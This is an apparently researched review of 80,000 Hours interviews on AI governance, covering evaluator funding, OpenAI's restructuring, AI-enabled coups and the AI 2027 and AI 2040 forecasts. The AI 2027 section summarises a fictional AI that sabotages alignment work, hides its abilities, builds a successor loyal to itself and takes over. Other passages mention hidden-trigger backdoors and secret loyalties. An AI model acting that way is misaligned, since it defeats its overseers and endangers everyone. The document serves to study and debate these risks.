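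Auditors also need a standard to audit against. Dafoe said it would be bad for the companies and for society if each company kept its own safety framework, and he wanted them to converge on a shared one.

Barnes also raised the problem of who pays evaluators. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading books while also earning consulting fees from the company, and it risked losing a large client if it objected. She suggested that AI companies pay into a shared fund for evaluators, so that no evaluator depends on pleasing one company. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already had a safety fund of about $10 million, which she called pocket change for its members.

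### Should safety-minded people work there?

Whether to join an AI company to make it safer is an important question for the audience of a careers charity, and Barnes's answer was mostly no. Many people have joined hoping to make their colleagues more cautious, but she thought their record was poor and said many had given up and left. She also thought most alignment research would go better outside the companies, where researchers can share their results with every company and avoid security rules that slow their work. She highly praised Redwood Research, a tiny group whose output she thought might plausibly match that of all the big companies' safety teams, though she admitted she might be biased. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris, interviewed in April, discussed how companies could safely get useful work out of AI that may be misaligned.

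The usual reply is that researchers need the newest models, which only the companies have. Barnes answered that if research goes much better with this year's model than with last year's, it will go better again next year, so today's work is a small part of what researchers will eventually achieve. By this argument, researchers should be preparing for later or buying time. The argument is weaker if little time is left, and Barnes conceded that it may be less true now.

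Barnes made exceptions for people who are good at internal politics, people who put known safeguards into products, and people who would blow the whistle. Dafoe seems to fit the first group, so the two disagree less than it appears. Barnes's advice may be right, but she also had an interest in giving it. METR was struggling to hire engineers against companies that offered valuable shares, and she used the interview to ask listeners to apply.

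### Misleading charts and unequal access

Ord criticised what AI companies tell the public, citing OpenAI's chart of its o1 and o3 models' results on the ARC-AGI puzzles. In Ord's 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin recalled that o3 solved around 80% of them, up from around 20%, which looked like a huge leap in a few months. But each step along the bottom of the chart represented ten times as much computing power, and o3 had used about a thousand times as much as o1. The chart was consistent with o3 being no more efficient than o1. For each puzzle, o3 made 1,024 attempts, each about as long as a 50-page paper, and gave the most common answer. It had also been trained on similar puzzles. When the people behind the test tried the version of o3 that OpenAI released, it scored about 50%.

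Ord doesn't think companies are usually trying to deceive anyone, and he suspects their charts confuse the companies too. The result didn't fairly represent what customers were about to get, but it was still a useful preview, since OpenAI matched it a year later at a tiny fraction of the cost.

Ord also worried about who gets to use the best models. For a while anyone could use the world's leading AI for $20 a month, which he compared to Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coke as everyone else. Then OpenAI added a tier at ten times the price. This gap may not last long on the open market, because the cost of any given level of ability falls so quickly. Ord was more concerned about companies and governments using models privately. A company could use a million times the normal computing power on one important internal task, and outsiders might never know, because existing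 rules focus on models that companies have released. Like Barnes, he wants governments to require companies to be more open about what they have in-house.

### How a few people could seize power

Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought wrote a paper with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, *AI-Enabled Coups*, on where such secret advantages could lead. He also discussed the paper on another podcast, AXRP, in the 2025 episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*.

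Davidson starts from an old point about power, which 80,000 Hours' *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* puts as "No person rules alone". A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and all of them can refuse. According to the 80,000 Hours show notes, military coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers and citizens resist them. There is also a slower, economic protection. Davidson said in his 80,000 Hours interview that industrialisation helped democracy to emerge because countries did better with an educated, free population.

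AI that can do all this work would remove both protections. If machines can fight, administer and build, it would no longer matter much if people refused to, and a government that keeps its citizens poor and powerless would no longer fall behind its rivals.

Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* covers three ways this could happen. AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. They might have secret loyalties built into them. Or a small group might have exclusive access to abilities nobody else can match, which is close to Ord's worry. Davidson's proposed safeguards include integrity checks on AI systems, shared control of military AI, and transparency about what AI can do and who is using it.

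The argument applies even if AI is aligned, because an AI that faithfully does what its owner wants is more useful to a plotter. Progress on alignment alone therefore wouldn't solve the problem and could make it worse. Secret loyalties look especially hard to rule out. Dafoe said in his own interview that someone can train a model to change its behaviour completely in response to a hidden trigger, and that this would be extremely hard for others to detect.

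One part of Davidson's case looked weaker by June. Wiblin told Ord that Davidson had described a future in which training costs so much that only a few companies, or even one, can afford it. If companies spend more on running models and less on training them, more competitors can survive. That would make a monopoly less likely but do little about the risk from a small group inside one company or government. The military route also depends on governments choosing to hand their armed forces over to AI, and Davidson's safeguards are much easier to put in place before they do.

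### The fight over OpenAI

The four emergency episodes on OpenAI were about who would control the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in early 2025 its nonprofit board still controlled the business and had a legal duty to make AGI benefit humanity. In December 2024 the company had proposed to end that control and leave the nonprofit with shares and a charitable programme.

On 10 February 2025 Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who was already suing the company, led a group of investors that offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. The board refused. But the offer put a public price on what OpenAI's managers wanted the nonprofit to give up, as Rose Chan Loui discussed on the show on 12 February. This mattered because a charity's board can't hand over a valuable asset for less than it is worth.

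In early March a federal judge declined to block the restructuring before a trial, but offered to hold the trial sooner. Chan Loui thought the ruling was still a bad sign for OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, and they could object to the plan even if Musk had no right to sue.

On 5 May OpenAI announced, after talks with both attorneys general, that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Chan Loui saw promise in this but wanted to know what "control" would mean. Tyler Whitmer, who had helped write a public letter against the restructuring, was much more suspicious. The business would still become a public benefit corporation, whose directors have to balance a public mission against shareholders' profits. The nonprofit would choose the business's directors rather than direct it itself. If OpenAI were about to release a profitable but dangerous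 model, the nonprofit might not be able to step in.

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and the power to appoint its directors. The attorneys general also won a condition that the directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security, which partly meets Whitmer's objection. That is much better than the December 2024 plan, but nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the Foundation would mostly be supervising itself. Musk's lawsuit continued after the restructuring.

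## Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later changed the policy and he kept them. He then founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts how AI will develop. On 3 April 2025 he published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. *AI 2027* is a period-by-period story of how AI might become far more capable than people by the end of 2027. About a million people visited the page in the first few weeks.

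Kokotajlo's interviews about the scenario that spring were on other shows. 80,000 Hours first covered it at length on 9 July, in Aric Floyd's 35-minute video *We're not ready for superintelligence* (2025). This was the first long video from the charity's new video programme, and 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) says the staff wanted "the broader public to enter the conversation". Messinger and Floyd's *New Video* (2026) reported in March that the video had recently passed ten million views. Luisa Rodriguez recorded her interview with Kokotajlo on 9 September, and the show released it in October with the video's soundtrack at the start.

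### What happens in the scenario

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company a few months ahead of its rivals. OpenBrain automates its own research first, hoping to outpace its American competitors and China. AI 2027 measures the effect with a multiplier on algorithmic progress, meaning progress from better methods rather than more computing power. At a multiplier of 3, OpenBrain makes as much of this progress in a week as it would in three weeks without AI.

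| Date in the story | OpenBrain's best AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a "scatterbrained employee" | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as the top research engineers | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, better than any human coder | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, in hundreds of thousands of copies | 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 |

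AI as a whole improves more slowly than these figures suggest, because about half of its progress comes from adding computing power, which grows at the normal rate. AI 2027 puts the overall speed-up in June 2027 at a factor of about 5.

In AI 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Rodriguez thought some people would find this hard to believe, like something from a spy film. Kokotajlo answered in his 80,000 Hours interview that security staff at AI companies had told him China had probably already penetrated the companies. He said the companies avoided stricter security because it would slow them down. In the story, the theft keeps China's leading company close behind OpenBrain, so anyone at OpenBrain who wants to slow down has to explain why China won't take the lead.

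By September Agent-4 is misaligned. It was trained to succeed at difficult tasks, but its honesty could be checked only in narrow areas, so it wants to keep doing research and gaining influence, and cares almost nothing about what people want. Agent-3, which monitors it, notices that Agent-4 does some alignment work better when random noise is added to Agent-4, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Somebody leaks the researchers' warning to the *New York Times*. The story then splits according to whether a committee of company leaders and officials decides to keep using Agent-4.

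In the race ending, they keep using Agent-4. It designs a successor loyal to itself, and the successor wins politicians' trust by being extremely useful. America and China build robot armies on the advice of their AIs. In 2029 those AIs negotiate a peace treaty that secretly serves their own interests, and in mid-2030 the system they create under the treaty kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

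In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers stop the copies of Agent-4 from communicating freely, question them separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut them down. They replace Agent-4 with a weaker AI whose reasoning they can read in English. OpenBrain loses its whole lead as a result by December 2027, and recovers only because the President has forced rival American companies to sell it most of their computing power. Humans stay in charge, but a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials holds the power.

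Kokotajlo doesn't recommend this ending. He and his co-authors wrote the race ending first, choosing at each point what seemed most likely to follow. Then they looked for the smallest change that would plausibly lead to a tolerable outcome. He told Rodriguez that the result "depicts humanity getting quite lucky". An appendix to *AI 2027* endorses the decision to slow down but not many of the other choices. Kokotajlo said a significant group of people at the AI companies are in effect aiming for this ending, since they want to win the race and then use part of their lead to work on safety.

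The authors didn't expect events to move as fast as they do in the story. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), the story's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the authors started writing, but his median moved to 2028 before they finished. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human coders was 2030, compared with March 2027 in the story. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year. The most likely year can be well before the median if a forecast gives a lot of weight to later dates. Rodriguez wrote in the show notes that Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2027, but in a question during the interview she put it at 2028. The authors added a clarification to the website in November 2025, more than seven months after publication. Wiblin later admitted that the hype of early 2025 "ran a touch ahead of what people actually believed".

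### A robot economy in a year

An AI would need robots to run power stations, mines and factories before it could do without people. Kokotajlo thinks these robots will come late, after companies have automated AI research and that research has produced superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at everything). He expects the physical world to become the main obstacle only after that. Governments would then want robots for their armies and investors would want them for profit, so there would be plenty of money to build them.

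AI 2027 bases its estimate of the speed of conversion on the Second World War, when American car factories switched to making bombers. It guesses that a million superintelligences could do something similar about five times faster, phoning every supplier and telling unskilled workers where each part goes. America builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. In the race ending, America and China begin in 2028 and make a million robots a month by the end of that year.

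Rodriguez objected that people often fail to do profitable things quickly because lobbyists get in the way, regulations take time to change, and workers are slow to learn new tools. She asked how much this would slow things down. "Enormously," Kokotajlo said. "That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027." He argued that wartime factories faced the same obstacles, so the historical cases already include the delay, and subtracting it again would count it twice. He would change his mind if someone found one specific bottleneck that no amount of intelligence could get around. People had suggested shortages of particular minerals, but none of those he checked came close to being one.

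Kokotajlo is right about the double counting, provided governments treat the project like a war. Rodriguez found that condition the hardest part to believe. Kokotajlo replied that a superintelligence would see the danger of falling behind and explain it to its government. But even a government that accepts that argument could face voters who don't want the factories.

The fivefold figure is much weaker. Kokotajlo argues that the best managers are far better than merely good ones, which suggests that people haven't reached the limit of what management can do. If Elon Musk builds things twice as fast as other leading industrialists, he reasons, a superintelligence should be at least twice as fast as Musk. That makes four, which he rounds up to "maybe like five times". The comparison is good evidence that some improvement is possible, but not of how much. Suppose better management could eliminate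 a share *m* of the time a conversion takes, and the rest goes on physical steps such as making and shipping machine tools. The greatest possible speed-up is then 1/(1 − *m*), so a fivefold speed-up requires *m* to be at least 80%. Nobody has shown that 80% of the time in wartime conversions was avoidable delay, and those factories already had some of the best managers in the country.

A speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* guessed that going from a working humanoid prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots would take 10 to 20 years. A fivefold speedup would cut that to two to four years. The story is at the slower end of that range. If output reached a million robots a month after one year and then doubled annually, the total would pass 100 million a little under three years later. So the two sides disagree mostly about the guess of a fivefold speedup.

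If AI 2027 underestimates how long factories take to build, that would delay the takeover much more than the arrival of superintelligence. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, separates bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as the time needed to build factories. If the factories took ten years, people would have longer to notice that something was wrong, but they would still be dealing with an AI much smarter than they are.

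### Why he moved his forecast to 2029

By September 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029. He gave it an 80% to 90% chance of arriving within roughly ten years. The remaining 10% to 20% covered much later arrivals, including after a long "AI winter" in which funding and interest collapse. He saw a higher chance, 30% to 40%, that current methods would stall within a few years, because he thought a well-funded industry would probably still find new methods by the mid-2030s.

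The immediate reason for the later date was that his team had improved its forecasting model. He also cited METR's time-horizon trend. If it continued in a straight line, he thought, AI would become capable of greatly speeding up research around 2030. Like Todd, he expected growth in computing power to slow around then, and he thought the acceleration and the slowdown were equally likely to come first.

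Another METR study affected him. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

Kokotajlo called the trial "hard mode" for AI, because the programmers knew their code so well and mostly had little experience with AI tools. But he had met people at AI companies who believed AI had doubled their overall pace, and the trial gave him a reason to doubt them. If AI that manages one-hour tasks already speeds up research noticeably, AI that manages month-long tasks should speed it up enormously. If the current gain is close to zero, that larger speed-up is further away. In a later reply to a reader, the AI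 Futures Project said the scenario had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025 because the trial wasn't out yet.

METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, found that programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, though the margin of error included no effect. Many programmers also withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI, which probably hid some of the benefit. The first trial is still good evidence that programmers misjudge their own speed, but it is no longer a good guide to what the tools can do.

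Kokotajlo gave less weight to the view that AGI needs a fundamentally new method, for example because current models don't keep learning on the job. He said experts have spent ten years naming things deep learning can't do, only for it to do them a few years later. That is a fair criticism of the experts, but it is weak evidence about this particular gap, on which Wiblin saw little visible progress in 2025. Kokotajlo's better argument is that AI may not need to close the gap first. Early aeroplanes used energy far less efficiently than birds but were still very useful, because people could pour in fuel. Similarly, a company could spend $10 billion training an AI to do AI research, then have it work on the remaining problems.

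### What he asked for

Kokotajlo gave humanity a 25% to 30% chance of a good outcome, and told listeners not to take the number too seriously. He wants companies to tell the public what their internal models can do, what they expect to build next and what warning signs they have seen. Keeping a breakthrough secret for six months does little harm today, but he thinks it could be far too long if the breakthrough is fully automated AI research. Until the law requires such disclosure, he wants employees to have a protected channel for telling the government.

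His larger aim was an agreement between America and China. While preparing the scenario, his team ran war games in which people played the two governments, the companies and the AIs. In probably most of the games, the players wanted a deal to slow down, but neither side trusted the other not to run a secret data centre. Kokotajlo therefore asked for more funding for hardware that can verify that both sides are keeping to a deal. Inspectors would need to track most of the world's chips, though not all, because a small hidden data centre couldn't keep up. Ideally, a device on each chip would also show whether the chip was training a new model or only running an existing one, without revealing secrets. With today's technology, he said, the two countries would more or less have to shut down each other's data centres and send people to check that the chips were cold.

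This research is worth funding even for someone who doubts his dates, because it takes years and would make any future agreement easier. The war games are weaker evidence that leaders will want an agreement, because the players had chosen to spend a day thinking about AI risk and didn't have to win an election.

### How the scenario has held up

The AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model on 31 December 2025. According to Wiblin, the team's first model didn't account for improvements to AI getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. A company whose AI writes nearly all its code might therefore only be keeping up its old pace. Adding this effect to the model pushed the team's forecasts back by one to two years. The omission is surprising because the forecast relies so heavily on AI speeding up research.

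In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo scored the scenario's predictions for 2025 in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace. If that continued, the takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay the takeoff further unless AI research assistants compensated. They also reported an average of 75% and a median of 84% across individual predictions, but thought this a worse measure and used the 65% figure.

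A score of 65% is good for such an aggressive forecast, but 2025 was one of the easier years to predict. AI 2027 based its predictions for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends, and warned that everything after that was much less certain.

Since then the results have been uneven. The story's Agent-2 is still slightly worse than the best human hackers in February 2027, whereas Claude Mythos, by Wiblin's account, had already overtaken them by April 2026. In research, real models are behind the story. Agent-2 is supposed to match a lower-ranking OpenBrain scientist at choosing research directions in January 2027, but Epoch AI's test suggests that public models were still well short of that in October 2026. This miss is more important because the story depends far more on research than on hacking. However, the companies may have better models that they haven't released.

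### AI 2040: Plan A

In September 2025 Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that his team's next big scenario, probably to be called "AI 2030", would describe what *should* happen. It appeared in 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*, and he returned to the show to discuss it on 27 and 28 July. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report that his median for the full automation of AI research was then the end of 2028. That isn't directly comparable with his earlier median of 2029 for AGI, but it shows that he still expected rapid progress.

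In Plan A, America and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The agreement has four principles:

- Buy time by keeping AI research at something like its normal pace.
- Publish all research on how companies train their models, while keeping customers' conversations private.
- Let other companies and countries catch up, so that no small group controls the best AI.
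- Keep the deal reversible, by destroying data centres built under it if it collapses.

The countries pause AI development in the mid-2030s, once AI outperforms top human experts, and use that AI to work on alignment for as long as necessary. The decade would still be very strange, with the economy roughly doubling each year and only 8% of Americans in jobs by 2036 or 2037. The rest live on a "citizens' dividend". Kokotajlo expects people to be rich and politics to be unrecognisable.

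The authors think verification is affordable. About 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and the verification equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The fourth principle looks much harder. If the deal collapses, each side has to destroy some of its most valuable property just when it fears the other is racing ahead. Without that destruction, the race would restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as before, so a failed deal could be worse than no deal.

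Timing is another problem. Rodriguez described the decision as one a president would face in 2028 or 2029. Kokotajlo's median forecast implies an even chance that AI research will be fully automated before the next president takes office in January 2029. He now thinks America should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. For example, he suggests making companies use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research. Congress could pass that without waiting for a treaty. He argues that it would slow China too, because Chinese companies largely build on American progress.

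The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Together these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that the world adopts the plan and avoids catastrophe. He thinks every alternative is worse. Rodriguez asked why companies couldn't take a month or two to fix alignment problems as they appeared. He replied that a capable, misaligned AI might hide the problem until it was too late to fix, and that most things take more than three months anyway.
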